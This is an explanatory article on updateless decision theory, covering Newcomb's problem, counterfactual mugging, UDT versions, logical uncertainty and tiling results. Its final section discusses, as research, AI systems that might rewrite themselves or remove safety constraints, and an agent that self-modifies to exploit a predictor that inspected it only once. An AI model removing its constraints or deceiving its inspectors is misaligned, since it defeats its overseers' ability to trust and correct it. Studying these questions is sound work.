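# Updateless decision theory: its formal versions, its need for logical induction, and its dependence on the model of computation

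## The decision problems and concepts behind the theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent judges its options by the beliefs it held before it observed anything, rather than its current beliefs. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed it in August 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. It addresses problems in which the two leading theories of choice, evidential and causal decision theory, lead an agent to do things it would have paid to prevent itself from doing. Much of the later work comes from the same forum and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group. The theory's basic idea is clear, but it has no agreed formal statement. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, set out two partial formalisations and considered neither fully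 satisfactory.

### Terms

A *utility function* u assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of those numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability. In the standard examples, one dollar counts as one unit of utility.

The *prior* p consists of the probabilities the agent assigns before it takes any observation into account. An *observation* o is all the information the agent has when it chooses, which in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) includes its memory. An *action* a is an option available to the agent after o. A *policy* π is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. For example, someone who may see clouds or a clear sky, and can carry an umbrella or leave it at home, has four possible policies: always carry it, never carry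 it, carry it only under clouds, or carry it only under a clear sky.

Choosing a policy by the prior sounds like a recipe for ignoring evidence. Mostly it isn't. The prior expected utility of a policy splits into one term for each observation:

E[u | π] = Σₒ p(o) · E[u | o, π(o)]

If the policy doesn't affect the probabilities of the observations, and what happens after each observation depends only on what the agent does there, the agent can maximise each term separately. The factor p(o) doesn't affect which action is best, so the best policy is to update on o and take the action that then looks best. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and a logarithmic rule scores the answer. An agent that works out the best answer to every possible history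 in advance, and never revises a probability, will state 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball, just as a Bayesian who updates would.

The two methods give different answers when an action in one situation changes the payoff in another. This happens only if something in the world responds to what the agent *would* do.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

In both standard theories, the agent updates first and then chooses. They differ in how the agent should imagine an action it has not yet taken.

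Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT) the agent treats its own action as one more piece of evidence. It conditions on the observation and on the action, and takes the action with the highest resulting expectation ("argmax" means the a for which the expression is largest):

EDT: argmaxₐ E[u | O = o, A = a]

Under *causal decision theory* (CDT) the agent counts only what its action would bring about. The formula differs by one operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality:

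CDT: argmaxₐ E[u | O = o, do(A = a)]

To evaluate "do(A = a)", the agent draws a causal graph of its situation, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. It deletes the arrows into its own action, sets the action to a, and works out the effects. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes an experiment that would in principle estimate these effects by randomly assigning actions to agents who are similar enough to oneself and face the same problem, then recording how they fare.

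The standard case that separates the two theories is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record, say 99% accuracy, has set out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. An evidential agent values taking only the opaque box at 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both at 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $11,000, so it takes only the opaque box. A causal agent reasons that its choice cannot change what is already in the boxes. If it gives probability q to the opaque box being full, it values taking both at 1,000,000q + 1,000 and taking only the opaque box at 1,000,000q. It therefore takes both whatever q is, and nearly always gets only $1,000.

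Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, thinks the causal agent goes wrong by deleting the arrows. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* he points out that taking both boxes correlates with the agent's source code, which correlates with what the predictor saw. Because the causal agent cuts that link, it expects a full box at the base rate even while it takes both. Many philosophers don't see a mistake. In a 2020 survey of the profession, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

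### Counterfactual mugging

Newcomb's problem sets the two theories against each other. Counterfactual mugging catches both.

Omega, an imaginary being that predicts perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid after heads, and gives the agent $100 if so and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all of this, and the coin has landed heads, so Omega is asking for the $10. Vladimir Nesov devised the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), with stakes of $100 and $10,000 and with Omega asking for the money on tails. Demski and colleagues use the version given here.

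The agent acts only after heads, so it has two policies, to pay or to refuse. Under the prior, paying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45, and refusing is worth $0. Once the agent has seen heads, paying is worth −$10, because it could have received the $100 only after tails, and refusing is still worth $0. Evidential and causal agents both update on heads and refuse, while an updateless agent pays because it still evaluates the policies under the prior.

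The updateless agent pays only when its prior makes paying worthwhile. If h is the prior probability of heads, paying is worth −10h + 100(1 − h) = 100 − 110h, which is positive exactly when h is below 10/11, or about 0.91. If the agent's prior says that Omega's coin lands heads 95% of the time, paying loses $4.50 on average, so the agent keeps its money. Paying can be worthwhile even if the predictor is imperfect. Dai requires only that choosing to pay makes a prediction of payment sufficiently more likely, which with a fair coin and these stakes means by more than ten percentage points.

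Commenters under Nesov's post found another way to change the answer, by imagining a rival being, No-mega, that rewards exactly those agents who would refuse Omega. Suppose the prior gives probability n to meeting No-mega, who pays refusers $100, and 1 − n to playing Omega's game. Paying Omega is worth 45(1 − n) and refusing is worth 100n, so paying wins only if n is below 9/29, roughly 0.31. The objection doesn't challenge the logic of the mugging, but it shows how much the verdict depends on the prior.

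*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an equivalent problem that needs no implausible beings, only a card game. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob has an incentive to be accurate, and he is good at working out how people like Alice play. Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is a player who shows low cards, Bob can infer that she has a high card whenever she doesn't show it. She then loses a full dollar, so her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents either way. Alice therefore does better on average by never showing, even though she gives up a sure gain when her card is low.

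### Dynamic inconsistency

Before the toss, an agent that follows EDT would sign a contract to pay, but after the coin lands heads it refuses. LessWrong's wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* calls an agent *dynamically inconsistent* if, in some cases, it would strictly prefer to commit early to a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. People who discount the future hyperbolically are also inconsistent. For example, they may value $100 in one week as much as $200 in two, yet much prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. Their relative valuation of the rewards shifts as the rewards come closer, whereas in the mugging the agent wants the same thing throughout and only its information changes.

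When exactly each agent would commit depends on how Omega makes its prediction. In the wiki article, Omega scans the agent at some point and later runs a copy of it.

| When the agent must decide | Causal agent | Evidential agent | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | pays | pays | pays |
| After the scan, before it learns the result | refuses | pays | pays |
| After it learns of heads | refuses | refuses | pays |

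The causal agent changes its mind at the scan, because from then on its decision no longer causes anything the copy does. The evidential agent still treats the copy's choice as correlated with its own, and changes its mind only when it sees the coin. Both columns assume that the agent gives no probability to being the copy inside Omega's simulation. An agent that does give this some probability may decide to pay on causal or evidential grounds.

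Soares and Fallenstein describe a case where EDT alone goes wrong. An investing agent gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly and knows whether the scandal is real, sends it a letter asking for $100 million in just two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't. An evidential agent that receives the letter pays, because conditional on paying there is no scandal. A causal agent refuses, because paying cannot undo a scandal. Under the prior probabilities, refusing is the better policy. A policy of paying loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million on average, while a policy of refusing loses 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million.

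An inconsistent agent with enough warning can protect itself by committing in advance. Nesov mentions a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it turns Omega down. In his problem, though, the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, too late to sign such a contract. UDT is meant to make the contract unnecessary, because the agent does what it would have committed to, even if it never thought of committing.

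The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, rejects the demand that people honour commitments they never made. He considers a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, and argues that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more. He grants that most people who do so leave with $1,000, while those who take one box mostly leave with a million. The same reasoning favours refusing Omega. Soares and Fallenstein reply that an agent that selects policies can always behave as if it had conditioned on its observations, whereas an agent that conditions cannot always imitate the best policy. That is true, but it won't persuade Schwarz, who already accepts that one-boxers end up richer. The two sides disagree about whether to judge the rationality of the single act or of the policy behind it, and UDT starts from the view that the policy should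 be judged.

### Origin

Nesov posted the mugging on 19 March 2009. By then Yudkowsky had discussed parts of his own *timeless decision theory* (TDT) but had not published it. On 13 August Dai wrote that he saw little hope of its appearing soon, and offered a theory that combined ideas from the forum with some of his own. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* notes that his post does not yet use the name "updateless". It also lists a March 2006 email that Dai later called a "proto-UDT". Yudkowsky published his paper on TDT in 2010. Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, picks one action at a time, and his 2010 revision, UDT 1.1, picks the whole policy.

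Both theories center on treating a decision as the output of an abstract computation, so that an agent in effect chooses for every copy and every faithful simulation of itself. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) handles that output much as a causal theorist handles an action, by surgery on a graph, while Dai's agent reasons in a more evidential style about what would be the case if its program returned a given output. TDT also lacks the updateless step, since its agent picks an action based on what it currently knows. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes TDT's answer to Omega as seemingly undefined. Soares and Fallenstein trace one half of Dai's proposal, the choice of policies, to the philosopher David Gauthier in 1994. They credit Wolfgang Spohn with reaching the other half, the idea of choosing an algorithm's output, independently of Yudkowsky.

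### Logical uncertainty

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about mathematical or computational facts that are already determined but that the reasoner has not worked out. (Demski and colleagues prefer "computational uncertainty".) For example, nobody has the means to compute the binary digit of π at position 10¹⁰⁰, so a sensible bettor gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each. The usual idealised Bayesian agent cannot do this, because it gives probability 1 to everything that follows from what it is certain of, and the digit follows from the definition of π. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, describes a version of the mugging in which Omega consults a binary digit of π instead of a coin. An agent that pays in this version gives up money for the sake of a mathematically impossible world.

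An agent that reasons about its own program faces the same difficulty even when the problem doesn't involve π. Dai models the agent as a program S that takes a string of all the agent's memories and sense data as input and outputs a decision. The world is a larger program that calls S. In the mugging, the world program subtracts money after heads if S, given "heads", returns "pay". After tails, it runs Omega's prediction program on S and adds money if the prediction is "pay".

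The code and the input determine what S returns on "heads", so that output is as settled as the digit of π. To choose, the agent must compare what happens if S pays with what happens if S refuses, and one of those suppositions is mathematically false. If the agent already knew which, it could not make the comparison by conditioning, because a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. It can't find out by running S to the end, because running S is the deliberation it is still carrying out. It must also form a view about Omega's program, which may have quite different code but an output that still correlates with its own. Dai assigned all of this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", a placeholder assumed to supply probabilities for the consequences of each possible output, and named logical uncertainty as an open problem.

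### What remains to be specified

The instruction to follow the policy that looks best by the prior therefore doesn't yet determine whether a program hands over $10. Its designer has to decide whether the program selects a reply to the current observation or a complete policy. The designer also has to specify whether Omega's prediction counts as a consequence of that selection, and whether causation, correlation or formal proof makes it one. One possible source for the program's beliefs about mathematics is a *logical inductor*, a computable process that assigns prices to mathematical sentences so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit them without limit. The kind of computer matters too, because an ordinary program cannot in general find out whether another program ever halts, while an imagined machine can if it has an *oracle*, a device that answers such questions.

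UDT also needs a prior, which its decision rule does not supply. Demski and Garrabrant observe that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation it might later face. This is easy to stipulate in a textbook problem but hard to arrange for an agent that is still learning what is possible. Even in the textbook problem, an agent whose prior probability of heads is above 10/11 keeps its $10.

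## From choosing an action to choosing a whole policy

Dai's 2009 algorithm chooses an action rather than a policy. In 2010 he explained that he had assumed an agent picking the best action at each point would follow the best policy. It may not, and the reason is easiest to see with the algorithm written out in full.

### The 2009 algorithm

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the program S receives its memories and sense data as an input X and must work out the consequences of returning each possible output Y. The most direct consequence is that every program that calls S on X receives Y. Dai also counts what happens in programs that contain different code, S′, that always gives the same output as S. S′ can also be related to S more loosely, for example by returning only the first bit of S's output or by agreeing with S on only some inputs. Omega's prediction program is one such S′.

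The designer doesn't know exactly which world program S is part of, so S carries a list of candidates, P₁, P₂ and so on. An *execution history* Eᵢ records how Pᵢ runs. The agent's preferences are represented by a utility function U on whole lists of histories, E = ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩. If its preferences about each program don't depend on what happens in the others, then U splits into a weight for each program and a utility for each program's histories. The weights act as a prior, although Dai introduces them as part of the agent's preferences.

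That leaves the "mathematical intuition", which links outputs to histories. Tyrrell McAllister's *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), a short note that drops the motivation and keeps the definitions, writes it as a function M. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if S returned Y on input X. The expected utility of Y is then

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

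and S returns the Y for which this sum is largest.

In Dai's own version of counterfactual mugging, the agent starts with $100. Omega asks for all of it after heads, and after tails awards $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would pay after heads. Suppose M assigns probability r to a prediction of payment if S returns "pay" on the input "heads", and probability s if S refuses. Paying leaves the agent with nothing after heads and an average of 100 + 10,000r dollars after tails, while refusing leaves it with 100 dollars after heads and an average of 100 + 10,000s after tails. If each side of the coin has weight one half, paying is worth 50 + 5,000r and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000s, so S pays when r exceeds s by more than one percentage point.

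S never revises a probability. It uses the input "heads" only to identify which of its outputs it is now choosing. If a program on the list never calls S on X, and nothing in that program depends logically on what S returns for X, S can leave the program out of the comparison. S doesn't need to set that program's probability to zero and scale up the rest, as a Bayesian would.

The algorithm's choice in the mugging depends on r and s, and Dai doesn't explain how M produces them. McAllister requires only that M's values be non-negative and add up to 1 for each pair of X and Y, and doesn't specify how much information about the programs' source code M includes. The algorithm can't choose an output until someone supplies M, and a designer can meet McAllister's requirements and still make any output optimal by having M assign high probability to good histories for that output and to bad histories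 for the others.

Dai acknowledged this, calling the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty a temporary placeholder. He listed translating human preferences into preferences about programs as another major open problem. Borrowing the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every mathematical structure physically exists, he suggested that the agent by default have preferences over all of mathematics, which makes both problems as hard as they can be.

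### Two formulas that mention themselves

Later writers usually replace M with ordinary conditional expectations under a prior p. Demski and colleagues give the two versions of the theory in this form (E is now an expectation, not a list of histories, and π* is the policy the agent actually follows):

UDT 1.0: π*(o) = argmaxₐ E[u | π*(o) = a]

UDT 1.1: π* = argmax_π E[u | π* = π]

A UDT 1.0 agent sees the observation o, then chooses the reply to o with the highest expected utility under the prior. It uses the same formula as evidential decision theory, except that it does not condition on the observation. A UDT 1.1 agent first chooses the best complete policy, then gives the reply that policy prescribes for o.

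McAllister's notation makes the same change by giving M a different argument. M(f, E) is the probability of the histories E if the agent implements f, a function from all inputs to outputs. The agent finds the best f without looking at its input, and if it remembers the answer, it never needs to calculate an expected utility again. A comment under Dai's 2009 post had suggested a similar approach, in which S imagines its creator filling in a table with the best output for every possible input, then returns the entry for X.

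The conditional formulas are stricter than Dai's original in that they use a single distribution, p, for every observation, whereas M can give unrelated sets of probabilities for the inputs "heads" and "tails".

π* appears on both sides of each formula, so the formulas seem to define the agent's policy in terms of itself. If the program tried to evaluate the right-hand side by running itself, it would start a copy, which would start another copy, and none of them would ever return an answer.

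The solution, which Demski and colleagues mention in a footnote, is a *quine*, a program that can reproduce its own source code without reading it from anywhere. A simple quine consists of a string of text and code that prints that string twice, once in quotation marks as data and once as instructions. If the string is the text of that code, the printout is the whole program. Instead of printing the text, the program can keep it and reason about it.

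So the designer writes a decision procedure that reasons about "the program with the following text", and uses the quine trick to make that text the procedure's own. The right-hand side then refers to what that program would return. The agent can have beliefs about this before it knows the answer, much as it can about a distant digit of π. To the agent, "π*(o) = a" means something like "I do a", which is neither a contradiction nor a tautology as long as the agent hasn't worked out its own policy.

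The quine makes the definition legitimate, but p still has to supply what the agent should expect if it does a, which is what Dai wanted from M.

### Red and green buttons

Demski and colleagues use a small game to show how UDT 1.0 fails. An experimenter asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks again. Pressing green both times earns $10, pressing red both times earns $5, and pressing one of each earns nothing. The experimenter explains these payouts before the game, and the agent remembers them throughout.

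Pressing green twice is best. But the agent sees something different on each turn, so under UDT 1.0 it makes two separate decisions, and in each it needs a belief about the other. Let q be the prior probability that the other instance presses red, and suppose that the agent's own press is no evidence about what the other instance presses.

Pressing red is worth 5q.

Pressing green is worth 10(1 − q).

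Red is worth more than green when 15q > 10, or q > 2/3. At q = 0.9, for example, red is worth $4.50 and green $1. If the agent has the same expectation about the other turn both times, it presses red twice and collects $5. Its expectation was correct, so it has no reason to revise it.

The agent will press green if it believes the two instances' choices are correlated strongly enough. Suppose it gives probability r to the other instance pressing red if it presses red itself, and probability g to the other pressing green if it presses green. The expected value of pressing red is then $5r and that of pressing green is $10g, so the agent presses red only if r is more than twice g. An agent that is certain its two presses match has r = g = 1 and presses green. With r = 0.95 and g = 0.4, it still presses red, because red has an expected value of $4.75 and green $4.

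These beliefs don't matter under UDT 1.1, because the agent conditions on a complete policy, which specifies its choice on both turns. Of the four policies, green on both turns is worth $10, red on both is worth $5, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so the agent presses green.

The failure comes from the two turns looking different. Demski and colleagues point out that if the experimenter didn't say which turn it was, an agent following UDT 1.0 would press green every time, because a single choice would then determine both presses.

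It also doesn't require erased memories. In an example from LessWrong's wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. An agent following UDT 1.0 takes the $10 if it thinks its counterfactual twin would do so with probability above 2/3, by the same arithmetic as before. An agent following UDT 1.1 takes the $20.

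### Two copies that must differ

Dai found the problem through a game between two copies of an agent. Omega tells the agent that it has just been copied, that the copies are numbered 1 and 2, and that it is copy 1. Each copy picks option A or B without talking to the other. If they pick different options, each gets $10. Otherwise they get nothing.

Dai asks what S(1) = A would imply about S(2). If it implies S(2) = A, then by symmetry S(1) = B would imply S(2) = B, and the agent expects to get nothing whichever option it picks. If it instead implies S(2) = B, then by symmetry S(1) = B would imply S(2) = A, so both options look worth $10 and the agent might as well pick A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also picks A, so they get nothing.

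Under UDT 1.1, the agent initially ignores its number and lists the four policies that assign an option to each number. Two of them give both copies the same option and earn nothing. The other two, "A for 1 and B for 2" and "B for 1 and A for 2", earn $10 per copy. These two tie, but the copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way. If they choose "A for 1 and B for 2", each copy then looks up its own number in that policy, so the copy given 1 chooses A and the copy given 2 chooses B.

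One can object that Dai's argument is unfair to UDT 1.0 because it assumes that the agent's beliefs treat the two copies symmetrically. Suppose the agent thinks copy 1 picks A with probability x and copy 2 picks A with probability y, independently. As copy 1, it values A at 10(1 − y) and B at 10y, and as copy 2, it values A at 10(1 − x) and B at 10x. If x is above 0.5 and y is below 0.5, copy 1 picks A and copy 2 picks B, so UDT 1.0 gives the right answer. If x and y are both 0.7, each copy picks B because it thinks the other will probably pick A, and they get nothing.

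The objection is correct that some mathematical intuitions would lead a UDT 1.0 agent to play this game perfectly. But the only reason to choose x above one half and y below it, instead of both above, is that we have already solved the game and know the agent needs those beliefs. UDT 1.1 finds the solution from the payoffs, as a decision theory surely should.

It does so only when all the agents share the same code and the same preferences. Two differently built programs might break the tie differently, and then they lose. Dai concluded that if reasoning about how one's outputs correlate can't always secure a good outcome among copies of a single agent, it may not be powerful enough to produce fair bargains between agents who want different things.

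### The number of policies

An agent following UDT 1.0 compares the actions open to it now. An agent following UDT 1.1 compares every way of assigning actions to observations. If there are |A| actions for each of |O| observations, that makes

|A|^|O|

policies. The person deciding about an umbrella had 2² = 4. With two actions and ten possible observations there are 1,024, which is still manageable.

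An observation includes the agent's memory, so the number of possible observations itself grows exponentially with time. For example, an agent that chooses between two actions at each step and receives one bit after each choice can face seven histories in three steps (one with no bits, two with one bit and four with two bits), so it has 2⁷ = 128 policies. Five steps give 31 histories and over two billion policies. Ten steps give 1,023 histories and about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ policies.

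Clever search can't avoid this in general. For any policy, there is a possible environment that rewards exactly that policy and punishes every deviation, so an agent that skips a policy may be skipping the only good one. Demski and colleagues conclude that nobody could build a powerful agent that fixes all its replies in one computation. A realistic agent has to do some new thinking when it meets a situation. They find UDT 1.0 more promising for that reason, despite the button problem, and also because it raises a question they find more interesting, which is when an agent can trust its later decisions.

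### Approximating the best policy by local choices

Alex Appel's *UDT1.01*, a series of posts that began in March 2024, tries to keep some of the benefits of choosing a whole policy while the agent still chooses one action at a time. Appel thinks that earlier work stalled because it allowed every conceivable environment. An agent that picks the best policy "by its prior" needs a prior that already contains a huge amount of information about how each policy would fare, and textbook problems simply give the agent that information. The standard response to such difficulties in learning theory is to restrict the class of environments and give up on doing well in all of them.

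Appel proposes a restriction called *local affineness*. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, so a given change in its input has the same effect from any starting point. Local affineness requires that, after each history, the probability of the next observation be an affine function of the probabilities with which the agent takes each action in each situation.

Counterfactual mugging meets this condition. If the agent pays after heads with probability x, Omega pays after tails with probability x, and raising x by 0.03 raises the chance of the prize by three percentage points no matter what the agent does elsewhere. The button game doesn't meet it, because an agent that presses green with probability x on the first turn and y on the second earns the $10 with probability xy, so the effect of x depends on y.

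This greatly shortens the description of an environment. For the agent with ten one-bit steps, a general environment requires a table whose number of entries has more than 300 digits, because it has to cover each policy separately. A locally affine one requires about four million numbers by Appel's formula, since the table only has to record how each action in each situation affects what follows each other situation. Environments that aren't affine can still have an affine approximation. The agent guesses its own policy and takes the derivative there, just as a tangent line approximates a curve near a point. The resulting "probabilities" still add up to 1, but for policies far from the guess some may be negative or greater than 1.

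Affineness also makes it possible to define how much one situation influences another. With two actions and two observations, Appel defines the *influence measure* as how much the probability of the next observation in situation b changes when the agent switches actions in situation b′. This helps with a common worry that updateless agents will stay bound forever by the foolish plans of their earliest selves. As a rule of thumb, if a situation's probability is much larger than its influence on the start of time, the agent will mostly try to make that situation go well. If the influence is larger, the agent will mostly follow its commitments to the past. A designer can then require that the fraction of occasions on which the agent defers to any particular early self shrink towards zero.

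Suppose an environment requires the agent to follow one plan exactly for all time, and no observation ever ends this requirement. Such an environment has high influence everywhere. Appel shows that it can't be locally affine if every policy must yield valid probabilities, because with that much influence some policy would push a probability above 1 or below 0.

Unfortunately, even affine probabilities aren't enough to make UDT 1.0 optimal, because expected utility may still curve. In Appel's Surprise Game the agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster, which is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with exactly the probability p that the agent fights. Expected utility is

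0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

which peaks at p = 1/4 with a value of 9/16. The best policy is therefore a random mixture, and how much a little more fighting helps depends on how much the agent already fights.

In Appel's proposal, the agent estimates its current policy, calculates which action it would be better to take slightly more often, and shifts its policy in that direction. A cruder variant just takes the action that the calculation favours. In the Surprise Game, the slope of the expected payoff is 0.5 − 2p, where p is the probability of fighting, so this cruder agent fights whenever it thinks its chance of fighting is below 1/4 and plays safe whenever it thinks the chance is higher. If it predicts itself well, its estimate stays near 1/4 and it fights about a quarter of the time, with no source of randomness.

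Climbing finds a local peak, which need not be the highest one. In the button game the expected payoff is 10xy + 5(1 − x)(1 − y), and its slope in x is 15y − 5, so the agent moves towards green only if it thinks its other turn is green with probability above 1/3. UDT 1.0 had the same threshold. An agent that starts out expecting red on both turns climbs to $5 and stays there. Appel accepts this risk and hopes that it matters less in practice, since gradient methods train neural networks well without any guarantee of reaching the best solution. This hope is reasonable, but it rests on an analogy, and the need to coordinate one's own decisions is the kind of structure that could make the analogy fail.

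An agent can plan in advance how to respond to rain, but to make a good plan it has to calculate things like how useful an umbrella would be, and it learns the results of those calculations too. Appel calls the rain a *plannable* observation and the results of the calculations *unplanned* ones. Extending the plan to cover every possible result doesn't help, because working out the larger plan takes more calculation.

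The agent therefore has to leave some decisions until later, and usually it should be glad to. In general

maxₐ E[f(x, a)] ≤ E[maxₐ f(x, a)]

where x is what the agent will learn and f is the payoff. For example, someone who wins $1 for naming the side a fair coin landed on expects 50 cents if she must answer before the toss and $1 if she may look first. A plan of the form "say whatever you see" does equally well, but only for things she knew to plan for. Appel's requirement is modest. An agent that reacts to unplanned information should never do worse, by its own estimate, than it would have done by committing to an action on plannable information alone.

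The result claimed for UDT1.01 also concerns small changes. Under assumptions that Appel calls "concerningly strong", when a small part of any way of responding to a plannable event is replaced with another algorithm, no other algorithm improves expected utility more than UDT1.01 does.

Appel also considers when an agent should leave a decision to its later self. Appel argues that an agent that takes its beliefs from a logical inductor would come to think it better to reason for longer before deciding. Appel considers the argument's most dubious assumption to be that, if the agent waits, it expects its later self's estimate of an action's value to be at least as high as the value of committing to the action now. This assumption fails against an opponent who can see a commitment but isn't clever enough to predict what the agent would do without one. It also fails if the later self will misjudge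 things in a predictable way, so UDT1.01 includes a correction for losses of this kind.

Otherwise the agent judges different effects of its action using beliefs it held at different times. For effects on the future, it uses its present beliefs. For effects on its own past, as when someone predicted its choice, it uses the beliefs of the past self that the prediction affected. For effects on a branch that didn't happen, as in counterfactual mugging, it uses the beliefs of the latest self that didn't yet know which branch it was in. Each of these selves was the best informed of those that could still have made a useful commitment. But the agent may break a past self's implicit commitment if the stakes turn out far higher than that self imagined.

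The fourth post reduces the computation again, using an idea from Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of choice that plans for the worst case over a set of environments. When Kosoy's agent updates on a history, it keeps two extra numbers: the probability of having reached that history, and the expected utility contributed by the cases where it didn't. These let the later self rank its options as the earlier self would have. Appel infers that an agent needn't trace how every situation affects every other. The agent may only need to estimate how an action in some future situation changes its expected utility now, perhaps just from the fact that such actions have tended to work out.

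For the agent with ten one-bit steps, this reduces how many numbers it must track from millions to about two thousand, though that count still doubles with every extra step. Grouping similar futures could make the computation manageable for a real computer, but Appel doesn't know a principled way to choose the groups.

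## When an updateless agent has no reason to rewrite itself

Before Omega tosses its coin, an evidential agent that can edit its own program can make itself pay without a contract, by rewriting the part that handles heads. An updateless agent would pay anyway, so it gains nothing from the rewrite. This is one of the main arguments for UDT, because a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if following it means switching to another one.

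### Tiling

Demski and colleagues make the argument precise using *agent-moments*, where each is an agent at the time of a single decision. One agent-moment *trusts* another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. A set of properties *tiles* if earlier agent-moments trust later ones that have those properties, even when the available modifications could remove them. The properties then repeat over time, like tiles across a floor.

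A property rarely tiles by itself. For example, an honest agent that reasons badly might wrongly conclude that it should stop being honest, so a proof that honesty tiles would also have to show that good reasoning tiles.

Causal decision theory doesn't tile. A causal agent that expects Newcomb's predictor to scan it tomorrow will rewrite itself today to take one box, since today's rewrite causes what the predictor sees. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) calls tiling a severe requirement that rules out most existing decision theories. His practical motive is that if an AI system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers are in effect fighting it, even if they never mean to give it that chance.

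Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling in 2013 for agents that act only on formal proofs, and ran into an obstacle from Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the obstacle doesn't arise for agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents tile. Demski's group knew of no published tiling theorem for UDT when they wrote *Understanding Trust*, and they present their own as mathematical sketches.

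### Rewriting a policy

A *self-modifying action* changes what the agent will do in other situations. For each such action a, the set mod(a) pairs each affected observation with the action the agent will now take after it. Each a also has a counterpart, â, that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, if a is a robot rewiring itself with a soldering iron, â is the robot pretending to rewire itself.

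Suppose a policy π takes the self-modifying action a after observation o. The policy elim(π, o, a) produces the same outward behaviour without that modification:

- After o, it takes â.
- After any observation o′ that mod(a) pairs with an action a′, it takes a′.
- After any other observation, it does what π does.

Repeating this until no self-modifying actions remain gives the *effective policy*, eff(π). In counterfactual mugging, for example, an agent might rewire itself before the toss so that it pays after heads, which its original program would refuse to do. Its effective policy is to pretend to rewire itself and then pay after heads.

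The definition requires that the process always end and that the order of the edits make no difference. Two edits that kept undoing each other would violate the first requirement. The paper also treats every edit as certain to work. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski describes a successor paper, *Communication & Trust*, which drops the special class of self-modifying actions and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

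The first theorem needs one assumption, *policy fairness*, which makes a policy's expected utility depend only on its effective behaviour:

If eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E[u | π* = π₁] = E[u | π* = π₂].

For any self-modifying policy π, the effective policy eff(π) contains no self-modification, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). By policy fairness, π and eff(π) therefore have the same expected utility. An ordinary policy can thus achieve whatever a self-modifying policy can, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers the self-modifying one. In the mugging, both are worth $45.

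The theorem still allows ties. A UDT 1.1 agent might rewrite itself, but only in ways that cost it nothing by its own prior.

### What fairness excludes

Every tiling theorem needs some assumption of this kind, because an environment could otherwise punish agents that don't rewrite themselves. In Demski and colleagues' examples, an environment can fairly punish an agent for walking east, since the agent can walk somewhere else, but not for being written in C++ rather than Python.

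Policy fairness also excludes less contrived environments. Suppose Newcomb's predictor reads the agent's program perfectly but doesn't notice that the program will edit itself. An agent whose program takes only the opaque box, but who rewires itself on the way in to take both, gets $1,001,000. An agent whose program already takes both boxes, and who only pretends to rewire itself, gets $1,000 because the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. The two agents behave the same outwardly but get different payoffs. The best ordinary policy earns $1,000,000, so a UDT 1.1 agent would rewrite itself for the extra $1,000.

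The theorem covers only environments that respond to what the agent ends up doing. That excludes a plausible case, in which someone examines the agent once, early on, and misses how it later changes.

Demski has since proposed a different criterion for which problems are fair. In *Coherent Care* (2026), a decision problem is a function that takes a decision procedure and returns an outcome. The outcome can depend on what the procedure does in any number of situations, but not on its source code. This rules out problems that punish an agent for being written in C++, but it still allows the careless predictor, who only has to check what the procedure does in front of the boxes and ignore the earlier rewiring.

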